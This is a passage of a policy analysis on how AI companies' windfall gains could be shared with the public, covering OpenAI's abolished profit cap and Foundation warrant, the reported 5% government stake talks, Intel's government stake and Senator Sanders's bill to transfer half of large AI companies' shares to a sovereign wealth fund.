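OpenAI has used both a junior claim and a warrant to share its gains with a nonprofit. It began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and the nonprofit owned everything beyond it. OpenAI set the cap at 100 times the investment for the first round, negotiated caps with each investor individually, and expected lower multiples in later rounds (OpenAI, 2019).

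In the terms used above, the nonprofit held a junior claim with *s* at 100% and a hurdle equal to the sum of everyone's caps. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and employees, in which case most of the gains would have gone to the nonprofit.

Outsiders could not work out how high the hurdle was. Microsoft was not part of the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. The online post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investments. It also cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach about 1,500 times after 15 years.

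The nonprofit may also have been owed very little before the investors reached their caps. Fortune (2023) described terms, first reported by Semafor and not yet final, under which Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it had recovered its investment. Microsoft would then have 49%, the other investors together 49%, and the nonprofit 2%.

### The Foundation's shares and warrant

OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025. Earlier that year, in a letter quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, Altman had argued that the caps made sense when it seemed that one developer might dominate, but no longer did. OpenAI also needed the money, and SoftBank and other investors had made some of their promised funding conditional on a restructuring, according to Nolan (2025) in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*.

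The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares in a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission. OpenAI's *Our structure* put the Foundation's stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion, when the deal closed. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. The Foundation also appoints the company's directors, whatever the size of its stake. Any new shares OpenAI has sold since will have reduced the 26%, unless the Foundation has protection that OpenAI has not described.

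The Foundation also holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in 2040. The number of shares depends on how far the price then exceeds a set level, so there is apparently no jump at the threshold. As OpenAI describes the terms, only the price at the end of the 15 years counts, so the Foundation would get no shares from the warrant if the price rose twentyfold by 2038 and then fell back to nine times its starting level.

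The deal valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, so if it issued no new shares, a tenfold rise in its share price would make it worth $5 trillion. If it increased its share count by half, the same rise would make it worth $7.5 trillion. A tenfold rise over 15 years takes growth of 16.6% a year, which is fast but possible without a windfall. A company whose annual profits were a tenth of its market value would be worth $5 trillion if it earned $500 billion a year, or 0.4% of GWP at the 2026 level.

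OpenAI's description leaves out the warrant's exact price and the number of shares it covers. More details may emerge if the company goes public. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI was worth $852 billion when it announced in June 2026 that it had filed for a public offering. Because the filing is confidential, it does not make the warrant's terms public.

### What the nonprofit gave up

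The two arrangements can only be compared with assumptions about the missing numbers. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, and at a cap of nine times it could have earned up to about $117 billion. Suppose that all the caps together came to $250 billion in 2025. They might have stayed at that level, or they might have risen by 20% a year, as the press reported, to about $3.85 trillion in 2040. For the new arrangement, suppose that OpenAI issues no further shares except under the warrant, and that the warrant gives the Foundation 10% of any value above $5 trillion. The Foundation would then have the following amounts in 2040:

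| OpenAI's value | Old terms, caps of $250 billion | Old terms, caps of $3.85 trillion | New terms, 26% stake and assumed warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | 0 | 0 | $65 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | 0 | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $1.15 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9.75 trillion | $6.15 trillion | $3.0 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19.75 trillion | $16.15 trillion | $6.3 trillion |

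If the caps had stayed at $250 billion, the old terms would be better for the Foundation at any value above about $340 billion, which OpenAI had already passed when it abolished the caps. If the caps had grown, the old terms would be better only above about $5.2 trillion. In a real windfall, the old terms would be better under either assumption. Even adding a warrant for half of all value above $5 trillion would bring the Foundation's total to only $10.75 trillion in the last row. In exchange for the old terms, the Foundation got shares that were immediately worth $130 billion and that keep some value if OpenAI merely does well.

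The table somewhat overstates the value of the old terms to the nonprofit. Each new investor would have added another cap, raising the hurdle, and the nonprofit would have been paid only after the investors had received their money. OpenAI might also have raised less under the caps and become less valuable, and a quarter of a large company could be worth more than everything above the caps of a small one.

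Critics still thought the price was too low. Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he thought a fair deal would have left it with more than half of the shares. The article presents the warrant as OpenAI's answer, which is hard to assess without knowing how many shares the warrant covers. The attorneys general of Delaware and California chose not to oppose the deal, but in the statements that Nolan reports, neither put a value on what the nonprofit gave up.

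The cap lasted six years. OpenAI had warned in 2019 that it might change the structure as the world changed, and the nonprofit that stood to gain from the cap also controlled the company that wanted to remove it. AMD cannot change its warrant to OpenAI's disadvantage without OpenAI's written consent. A similar consent requirement would protect the Foundation only if the people making its decisions were independent of the company. When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI planned to move one of the seven off the company's board within a year.

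## Nonvoting shares donated before any windfall

A high hurdle gives a company's owners many years to weaken a claim or bargain it away. A developer could avoid this by donating a small block of shares now. These shares would carry the same right to money as the founders' shares, but no votes and no conditions.

If the nonvoting shares are donated before any windfall, nobody has to decide whether the company has passed a threshold. As with junior shares, the recipient is already an owner when large profits arrive. A large dividend could make junior shares worthless, but it pays the holder of nonvoting shares as much per share as it pays the founders. A merger does too, if its terms treat voting and nonvoting shares alike.

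The recipient also gains from growth that falls short of a windfall. On Anthropic's first day of trading, a fund with 5% of the shares would have gained about $12.5 billion, while the illustrative cash schedule would have paid nothing.

A 5% stake can pay more than the cash schedule until profits are well past the windfall threshold. Suppose a company pays corporate tax at 21% and distributes the rest of its profit. The holder of 5% then gets about 4% of pre-tax profit at any profit level. The cash schedule pays less until profit reaches about 1.2% of GWP, or $1.5 trillion a year at the 2026 level.

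The drawback is that the owners bear the full cost when they donate the shares. O'Keefe and colleagues could multiply a distant payment by a 1% probability, but a donated share is certain to be given up. Giving away 5% of a company worth $1.75 trillion costs the other owners $87.5 billion. A start-up could donate 5% cheaply, but doing so gets more expensive for the leading developers as they grow. Five percent of OpenAI was worth $25 billion at its October 2025 valuation and $42.6 billion by the following March, though part of the increase was cash from new investors.

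### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

*Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published by OpenAI in April 2026, proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. OpenAI did not specify who would contribute, writing only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together how best to seed the fund. The fund "could invest in diversified, long-term assets", which The Decoder describes as covering both AI companies and the wider economy. Its returns could go directly to citizens.

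OpenAI did not specify the fund's size, funding formula, governing body or timetable. The proposal doesn't commit OpenAI to donating shares, and a fund that started with tax revenue would fit the description equally well. A fund that started with OpenAI shares would have to sell many of them to diversify its assets. It would also serve only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's people.

OpenAI called its suggestions "intentionally early and exploratory" in *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a newsletter issued with the paper. OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by June, according to the project's web page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In August, it awarded grants to 14 independent projects to test and develop ideas of this kind, as it announced in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

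### The talks with the Trump administration

According to Quartz, Altman first suggested to the administration in 2025 that AI companies donate equity to start a public fund. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the proposed gift at 1% to 5% of OpenAI.

President Trump discussed the idea with reporters on June 5, 2026, saying, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, 2026). He named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI as companies in which the government might take stakes (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). The 5% figure became widely known on July 2 through a Financial Times report. The newspaper also reported that Altman wanted every leading AI company to contribute the same percentage, according to Moon's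 *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who described the conversations as very preliminary. One possibility was to put the shares into Trump accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children.

There was no sign that other developers had agreed. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* lists Anthropic, Google and Meta as the companies that OpenAI hoped would join, and cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake. Axios quotes a related proposal from Anthropic for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people investments in advance, with priority for those whose jobs are most exposed to AI. The proposal supports spreading the ownership of capital but does not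 offer Anthropic's shares.

The Congressional Research Service noted in an August 28 brief that no details of the White House discussions had been released as of July. No agreement appears to have become public by early December. The 5% is therefore still a reported offer, and it is not known whether the shares would carry votes, who would hold them or when the holder could sell.

### Intel as a model

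The administration already owns part of the chipmaker Intel, on published terms. In August 2025, the Department of Commerce agreed to take up to 433.3 million new shares, about 10% of the company, for $8.87 billion. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 22, a report to the securities regulator, divides the money into two parts:

- $5.695 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, for 274.6 million shares at $20.74 each;
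- $3.175 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military, for 158.7 million shares at $20 each.

The average price is $20.47. The government had already awarded Intel this money but had not yet paid it, so Intel gave up shares for funds it had hoped to receive without giving up any. In that respect, the deal was closer to a donation than the price suggests.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27, the day the deal closed, lists the conditions that the government dropped in return. They included project milestones, workforce rules and a duty to pay the government a percentage of each project's free cash flow (the cash left after investment) above set thresholds. The government thus exchanged a small windfall clause for ordinary shares, which have no such threshold.

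The government's Intel shares carry votes, although it took no seat on the board. It must vote for the board's candidates and proposals and against any others. It may vote freely only on a few matters, such as a proposal to breach the agreement or damage Intel's relationship with the government. Intel warned its investors that this arrangement would reduce the influence of other shareholders. In a contested election, the directors would start with about a tenth of the votes. Nonvoting shares would leave the balance between directors and other shareholders unchanged.

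The government also received warrants for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. They expire after five years, and the government can exercise them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. The warrants therefore penalize Intel for selling the factories. If Intel's shares were trading at $100, the government would gain about $19 billion by exercising them, before dilution.

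By July 2026, Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% since the deal, according to Axios. An increase of that size would make the government's $8.87 billion stake worth about $44 billion. The actual value may have been somewhat higher, because the government had paid less than the market price. The $44 billion includes the Secure Enclave shares, which a third party holds until the government pays for them. Each $10 change in Intel's share price changes the value of the full 433.3 million shares by $4.3 billion.

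The rise came during a rally in chip stocks, although Intel did much better than the industry's main index. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, offers another explanation. Co-host Sebastian Mallaby cited a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had phoned the heads of other technology companies and urged them to buy from Intel. If the calls worked, the government's gain came partly from its own pressure on Intel's customers.

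Taxpayers have yet to see this money. The government could not sell its shares during the first year, and after that it can sell them only through offerings that a group of banks places with many buyers. Intel registered the shares for resale in September 2025 because the agreement required it, so the registration is not evidence of the government's plans. Mallaby doubts that the government will sell, since a sale would undercut the effort to strengthen Intel. His guest Jonathan Hillman, who tracks these deals for the Council, said officials were paying very little attention to how they would exit them.

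The legal basis is also weaker for an AI company. The government used money that Congress had already provided for chips, but a lawsuit still claims that Congress had to authorize the purchase. OpenAI has no comparable grant to exchange for shares. Axios expects a deal with the AI developers to need an act of Congress.

### What the shares would be worth to each citizen

Five percent of a company worth $1 trillion is $50 billion, or about $147 for each of 340 million Americans. The table shows the same calculation for OpenAI and Anthropic at recent valuations, and for a gift of 1%, the low end of the reported range.

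| Company value | 1% stake | Per person | 5% stake | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion, for illustration | $10 billion | $29 | $50 billion | $147 |
| OpenAI in March 2026, $852 billion | $8.5 billion | $25 | $42.6 billion | $125 |
| OpenAI at the price it sought by December, $1.25 trillion | $12.5 billion | $37 | $62.5 billion | $184 |
| Anthropic after its first day of trading, $1.75 trillion | $17.5 billion | $51 | $87.5 billion | $257 |

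These amounts are the value of each citizen's shares, and each citizen would get them only once. While the fund keeps the shares, it has no cash to pay out unless the company pays dividends. If the $1 trillion company paid a dividend of 2% of its value, the fund would receive $1 billion, or about $3 per person per year. The fund could pay about $6 per person per year by selling 4% of its shares every year, but the share price would have to keep rising for those payments to last.

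The payments would not be large even after a windfall. A company with profits of 1% of GWP that paid tax and distributed the rest would send a 5% holder about $49 billion a year, or $144 per American. The online post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that the offer is a bad bargain whether or not AI is hype, because the shares will be worth little if it is, and 5% is far too little to cover the damage if it is not. 5% does seem too little for a person who loses a job, if OpenAI is the only contributor.

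Contributions from many companies would help more. Mallaby estimated that 5% of the shares in the 12 largest American companies with AI businesses, including Apple, would come to just under $20,000 for each citizen under 18, or about $4,000 per person if divided among all Americans. He thought even the larger sum would not make up for severely damaged career prospects. Most of those companies are not AI developers in the usual sense, and none of them has offered any shares.

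Universal Asset Owners describes the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue, as the model for OpenAI's idea. Alaska created the fund in 1976, began paying residents six years later, and paid each of them about $1,000 in 2025, according to CFR. But Alaska adds new oil money every year, while the shares would be donated only once. The Sanders bill would also transfer shares only once, though the stake would be ten times as large.

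If OpenAI issued new shares for the fund, it would dilute every existing owner, including the OpenAI Foundation, which is a charity. Assuming the Foundation still owned 26% of the company, it would bear about $11 billion of a $42.6 billion donation. That money would go to American citizens instead of being available for the Foundation's mission, which covers all of humanity.

### Donating shares that have no market price

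Until OpenAI lists its shares, nobody can say exactly what 5% of it is worth. Mallaby distrusts the March valuation because, by his account, OpenAI had raised only about a third of the $122 billion it announced. Investors in private companies also usually buy preferred shares, so a valuation that applies their price to every share can overstate the value of ordinary shares, particularly nonvoting ones.

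Valuing the shares is a smaller problem for a gift than for a purchase, because the fund gets its 5% whatever the price and the taxpayer cannot overpay. The fund needs a price when it sells shares, credits them to citizens' accounts or compares one developer's contribution with another's, and most of that can wait for a public offering. Anthropic's shares have had a market price since November, so a donation from that company would not raise this problem.

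### Whether the gift buys political favor

When the Financial Times reported the offer, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favor with the administration. Hillman has called this kind of stake political insurance. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests the developers may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

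Nobody has produced evidence of a bargain over the release of models, but a company can benefit without one. Mallaby thinks a government stake would signal to investors, before OpenAI's public offering, that the government will send the company business. Lutnick's reported calls on Intel's behalf show how that could happen. The benefit to OpenAI might then exceed the cost of the shares, and the public would be paying, through government contracts, for the shares it was given.

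If every leading developer gave the same percentage, as Altman proposes, none of them would gain an advantage over the others. Companies outside the group might still be at a disadvantage. David Sherman of io.net, a cloud computing network that serves smaller developers, told Axios that a stake would give one AI company "a government stamp of approval" while others struggled to get computing power. Congress could reduce the problem further by fixing the terms in law and giving the shares to an independent trustee. A developer would also have less to bargain with if it donated the shares irrevocably before it was awaiting any decision.

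Foreign governments may suspect favoritism even where there is none. Quartz compares the situation to American suspicions of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and asks whether allies would trust an AI company that the United States partly owned. Intel, which made 76% of its 2024 revenue abroad, warned investors that the government's stake could bring new restrictions in other countries.

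Senator Elizabeth Warren objects that a government with a stake in a developer has a reason to rescue it in a crisis and to be lenient on safety rules until then. The stake alone is a poor financial reason for a rescue, because a government with 5% of the shares would gain about five cents of every dollar a rescue added to the company's value. In November 2025, when no stake existed, Warren was already asking the White House to rule out a bailout because she feared that the industry's debts could endanger the whole economy. But if millions of families held the shares in their children's accounts, a fall in the price would put more pressure on politicians than the government's own loss would.

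The effect on regulation is a more serious concern. If a safety rule lowered OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion, long before the rule produced any benefit. Supporters could reply that the government already has a larger interest in the company's success, since it takes 21% of taxable profits and a 5% stake would add only about 4 percentage points. But the government collects that tax from whichever companies succeed, so it has little reason to favor any one of them until it holds a stake in OpenAI alone. Equal stakes in all the leading developers would remove that preference, but the government would still gain from high share prices across the industry.

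## A compulsory transfer of half the shares

OpenAI reportedly offered the government up to 5% of its shares. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825) would take half the shares of every large AI company, whether or not the company agreed. Sanders introduced the bill alone on June 18, 2026, and it went to the Senate Finance Committee. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, showed no further action by mid-August. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill is unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The bill is still the most detailed plan for a tax paid in shares.

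### Which companies would pay

The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from four kinds of business: AI data centers, the chips and other hardware that go into them, advanced robotics, and AI models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. It would cover chipmakers such as Nvidia as well as model developers. The threshold is low for the leading companies, since Anthropic takes in $200 million in about a day at its third-quarter pace.

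A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and only the AI part would owe the tax. Alphabet, for example, would have to split its AI models and data centers from its search engine, which relies on both. The separated AI company could not lend to other kinds of business, own shares in them or have directors in common with them. Large corporate splits usually take a year or more, so the 90-day deadline looks unrealistic.

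### How a company gives up half of itself

To give the fund half, a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more, halving each old share's claim on the company. If the company is worth $100 billion, the value of each old share falls from $1 billion to $500 million. The U.S. Senate bill would override any limit in a company's charter on how many shares it may issue. A company that issues too few shares to the fund would owe enough extra to bring the fund's stake to 60%, a total of 150 new shares for every 100 old ones.

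The new shares have to match the old ones class by class. This halves what the private owners hold as a group, but some of them lose more than others. Suppose the bill applied to Marlow, the invented company with $30 million of bonds and $20 million of preferred shares, and a buyer then paid $150 million for it. The bondholders would get $30 million and the two sets of preferred shares $20 million each, leaving $80 million for the ordinary shares, half of which belong to the fund. The old preferred shareholders would still get their $20 million, while the founders and staff would get $40 million instead of $100 million. In a $10 billion sale, the founders and staff would lose almost exactly half.

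Sanders describes the tax as one-time, but a covered company that later issued shares to investors or staff would have to issue the same number to the fund. This protects the fund from dilution, but it makes new share capital very expensive. Suppose a company half owned by the fund wants to raise $100 million from new investors for a project. However many shares it issues, the old and new private owners together will hold half of the company. The new investors need shares worth $100 million, so the old private owners gain only if the project adds more than $200 million to the company's value. This problem doesn't arise if the company borrows the money or uses its own profits, because the fund then bears half of the cost. But young AI companies often have no profits and limited credit.

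### The $7 trillion fund and the $1,000 payment

Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. No more than four could belong to the same party, and none could own shares in a covered company.

Each year, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments to the public and on needs such as health care, education and housing. The bill authorizes this spending, but Congress would still have to vote for it. The U.S. Senate summary of the bill estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion "at current valuations" and could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people.

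The first is harder to check, because the summary does not list the companies it counts. A half share worth $7 trillion implies AI businesses worth $14 trillion. At their private valuations in July, half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic came to about $1.05 trillion, or 15% of the $7 trillion. Most of the rest must come from chipmakers, data center owners and the AI businesses of companies like Alphabet and Microsoft. The businesses in this last group have no share price of their own, so their value depends on how much of the parent company's value one attributes to AI. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* put half of the top seven AI companies at only about $2.5 trillion. The $7 trillion estimate also assumes that investors would value the companies as highly after the law passed as before.

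It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Sanders told reporters that it would come from company dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. Private shareholders would own the other half, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. The tax scholar Avi-Yonah points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026) that AI companies do not typically pay dividends. The fund would have to sell shares to raise money, and might eventually run out of shares.

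The bill says that no payment "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares. This seems to leave the commissioners free to sell them, although Roll Call reported that the fund could not. If they sold 5% of the fund's holdings every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years.

Sanders's Senate office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund's half of the companies would still lose value, and payments to citizens would shrink as a result.

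### The case for taking shares

Sanders argues that the public has a claim on AI because the public produced the books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations that companies used to train their models, mostly without permission or payment. The bill therefore calls AI a public resource. The law professor Ilya Somin objects, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), that almost everything people make depends on earlier knowledge, including houses, refrigerators and his own books, so the same argument would justify taking half of any of them. He adds that if AI companies broke copyright law, the authors can sue, and that giving the shares to the government does nothing for those authors.

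*Sharing the Algorithm*, a 2025 article by law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, is the bill's intellectual basis and offers a partial answer. Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a remedy for society as a whole because much of what the developers collected, such as ordinary people's conversations, faces and voices, came from the public at large. They also cite a 2025 settlement that gave people who had sued Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, a 23% stake in it. The settlement shows that shares can serve as compensation, though the stake went to the injured people rather than the general public.

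The collective-knowledge argument supports some payment, but it is not a reason to set the figure at half. It also applies to people outside the United States, because writers all over the world contributed to the training data. The bill declares that the wealth "must benefit humanity", but its payments would go to people in the United States.

Supporters also expect little from voluntary gifts. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, an essay for the Law and Political Economy (LPE) Project, Bearer-Friend and Polcz predict that a negotiated deal would produce nonvoting shares or a revenue-sharing contract, which this administration or the next could undo. They suspect the companies would get weaker regulation in return. A statute would apply the same public terms to every company.

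They argue more broadly that governments tax only in cash out of habit, although the richest people hold their wealth mainly in shares. An AI company can be worth $1 trillion before it has any taxable profit, so an income tax collects nothing from it, and a large cash tax on its value could use up the money it needs to operate. A tax paid in shares takes no cash from the company and, as with a donated stake, does not require the Treasury to value the company first. If the company grew from $100 billion to $1 trillion without raising new money, the fund's stake would grow from $50 billion to $500 billion with no further tax.

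Shares also change what a company gains from accounting tricks. Avi-Yonah quotes Bearer-Friend and Polcz's complaint that companies now report large profits to shareholders and none to the tax authorities. A government that owns the same shares as other investors benefits from whatever benefits them. Avi-Yonah also describes the economist Dean Baker's proposal to replace the 21% corporate tax with a 21% public stake. S. 4825 would leave the corporate tax in place. A covered company would pay 21% of its taxable profit in tax, and the fund would own half of the remainder, leaving private owners with 39.5% of pre-tax profit instead of 79%.

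### Half at once or a little every year

Sam Altman proposed a tax payable in shares five years before the Sanders bill. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, companies above a certain size would give 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, to an American Equity Fund. Landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. Every adult citizen would receive money and shares each year.

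The table compares what private owners would keep under the two plans. Every share a company hands over counts as public, whether a fund or individual citizens hold it.

| Years after the tax begins | One transfer of 50% | 2.5% every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 77.6% |
| 20 | 50% | 60.3% |
| 28 | 50% | 49.2% |
| 50 | 50% | 28.2% |

Investors would take the future cost of the yearly levy into account at once, so it would be harsher on today's owners than it looks. Suppose a company distributes 2.5% of its value to shareholders each year, the levy never ends, and the business does equally well with or without it. Today's owners then lose about half the value of their shares, much as they would under S. 4825. If the company distributes 5% a year, they lose about a third. If it pays nothing for its first few decades, they can lose well over half, because the levy takes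 most of their stake before the first dividend.

Reboot's *equity tax* presents a wealth tax on companies, paid in their own shares, as a way to tax large fortunes without discouraging investment. Such a tax takes none of the company's cash, but an investor who expects to give up half of the shares' value will still pay less for them.

The main advantage of a yearly levy is that no company loses half its shares on the day it crosses a threshold. Congress could also lower the rate if investment fell, whereas returning half of an industry's shares would be very difficult. But a fund that receives half the shares at the start holds them during the company's fastest growth, when a yearly levy would have collected only a small stake.

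Avi-Yonah warns that collecting shares every year would be strange when a company has no profits and could completely dilute its private owners. At 2.5% a year, the owners' stake never quite reaches zero, but they lose their majority in the 28th year. Bearer-Friend and Polcz chose a one-time tax because they did not want the government to acquire a controlling interest, so a stake of half seems to go beyond what their article envisaged. They still support the bill, and say in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) that it took up their framework.

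### Tax or taking

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", but taxes require no compensation. If a court decided that S. 4825 was a taking rather than a tax, the government would owe the owners the value of the shares it took, which Sanders estimates at $7 trillion, and that would defeat the purpose of the fund.

Somin considers the transfer an obvious taking. He argues that shares are property, and that the government can no more take half of them than half of a house. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, the Supreme Court found a taking when New York required a landlord to give up a small part of a roof for a cable box. Somin argues that calling the transfer a tax changes nothing, because otherwise the government could take a house by demanding payment in land-use rights. He also stresses that Sanders wants control of the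 companies as well as revenue. He wrote before the bill's text came out, but most of his argument applies to it.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that issuing new shares only dilutes the old ones and does not confiscate them. This description is correct, but a court may care more that the owners lose half of their claim. Their better argument is that taxes do not have to be paid in cash. In *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster businesses paid in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. The Court regarded shells as ordinary articles of commerce, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz think shares qualify too.

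They acknowledge that the hardest test is whether shares are fungible, meaning one unit is as good as another. On one reading of the case law, demanding money or something interchangeable with it is a tax, while demanding a particular asset is a taking. Financial markets often treat listed shares as equivalent to cash, but no court has decided the point. Shares in a private company are much less like cash. The bill also requires the company to hand over its own shares, including their voting rights, and does not let it pay in dollars instead.

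Their article cites three further signs that courts use to tell a taking from a tax, and the bill gives mixed results:

- A taking typically falls on one owner, and a tax on a broad group with something in common. The bill covers every company above a threshold, but only in a few industries.
- A taking concerns a particular piece of property. Here the property is half of the company's own equity.
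- A taking serves a particular public purpose, and a tax the general welfare. The payments to citizens look like general welfare, while the fund's mandate to influence AI companies looks more specific.

The Constitution also requires a "direct" tax to be divided among the states by population, which would be unworkable for companies concentrated in a few places. The bill's tax is labeled an excise on AI activity, but the amount depends on the company's equity, not on how much AI it sells. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say their proposal could count as an excise but would probably resemble a property tax in economic effect. They consider the scope of the direct-tax rule far from certain.

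The Congressional Research Service says only that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill's constitutionality. The takings objection seems strong against a transfer of 50% of a company's shares, with voting rights and no option to pay cash instead. It would be weaker against a tax of a few percent, set in dollars, that a company could pay in either cash or shares. But such a tax would require the Treasury to value each company, and one attraction of taking shares is that it avoids this.

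### Investment, relocation and new entrants

Suppose a start-up has a one in ten chance of becoming worth $10 billion and will otherwise fail. Ignoring risk and delay, investors would value it at $1 billion. If the fund will take half of any successful company, they would value it at $500 million, and some start-ups that could have raised money will not. The Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research center, argues that the wider economy would lose too, because thousands of other businesses build on what AI companies develop.

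Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that their tax would reduce investment and slow AI development. They expect enthusiasm for AI to survive the tax, though they call any such prediction speculative, and they think the harms of AI matter more than the delay. People who believe AI is advancing too fast would welcome the delay, but it would also leave the fund with less money to distribute.

In theory, a tax that investors expected never to be repeated would do little harm to existing companies, because nothing they did later would change what they owed. But S. 4825 also charges companies when they issue more shares, so their later decisions do affect what they owe. Investors would also have to believe that Congress would not repeat the tax, which is difficult when two of its supporters, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, suggest in their LPE Project essay that taking 2% of the shares of every listed company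 could pay for a trillion-dollar reparations fund.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster* warns that companies would organize themselves to stay below the bill's threshold. A robotics company with $199 million in receipts would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would give up half its shares, and its value would have to double before its owners recovered their loss. The bill counts companies under common control as one, so an owner could not avoid the transfer just by splitting the business. The threshold would hardly affect a leading developer, which passes it within days, but a smaller company might stop growing or sell out early. Rates that rise with company size, which Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention as an option, would remove most of this incentive.

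New companies would have a further disadvantage. Established ones can pay for growth out of profits, but a newcomer above the threshold would have to give the fund a free share for every share it sold. A bill aimed at a handful of powerful companies could therefore protect them from competition.

Sanders's drafters anticipated relocation. A company that moved its legal home abroad would still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its management stayed in the United States along with at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income. There is an exception for companies with substantial business in the new country. These rules make it hard for OpenAI or Anthropic to move abroad only on paper, but they cannot stop a founder from starting a new company in London or Singapore. The tax also covers foreign companies, though the Treasury would struggle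 to make a Chinese developer issue it shares.

### Norway and Alaska

Sanders presents his fund as a version of what Norway and Alaska already have. The Hoover Institution replies that Norway built its fund, now worth about $2 trillion, from oil revenue, whereas AI is not a natural resource and its value depends on private companies continuing to innovate. The collective-knowledge argument does not fully resolve this objection. Even if the public has as good a moral claim to AI as to oil, the next generation of AI models, unlike oil, will not exist until somebody pays to develop it.

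The AI fund would also be less diversified than Norway's and Alaska's, which invested oil income in a wide range of assets so that citizens would depend less on one industry. It would keep its shares in the companies it taxed, as if Alaska had put its savings into oil companies. If AI shares lost half their value, a $1,000 payment would become $500. One argument for concentration is that AI shares would probably do well if AI replaced many workers, which is when people would most need the money. This holds only if the profits go to the companies in the fund and not to their customers or foreign rivals.

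Alaska's experience with payments is more relevant. Its fund holds $91 billion, reports Schena (2026) in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*. Alaska has kept up its payments to residents for more than 40 years, but the amount varies: more than $3,200 in 2022, $1,000 in 2025 and $1,200 for 2026. The fund holds roughly $123,000 for each of the state's 740,000 or so residents, and this year's payment is about 1% of that. The fund also supports the state budget. The AI fund would start with about $20,600 per American, and it could pay $1,000 a year only if Congress sent the entire 5% to citizens, leaving none of it for the bill's other purposes.

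Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, point to another comparison, the government stakes in Volkswagen and Renault. These cases show that public and private owners can share a large company. They offer little evidence about the effect of acquiring the stake through a tax, which Bearer-Friend and Polcz call the most unusual part of their plan.

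### The survey

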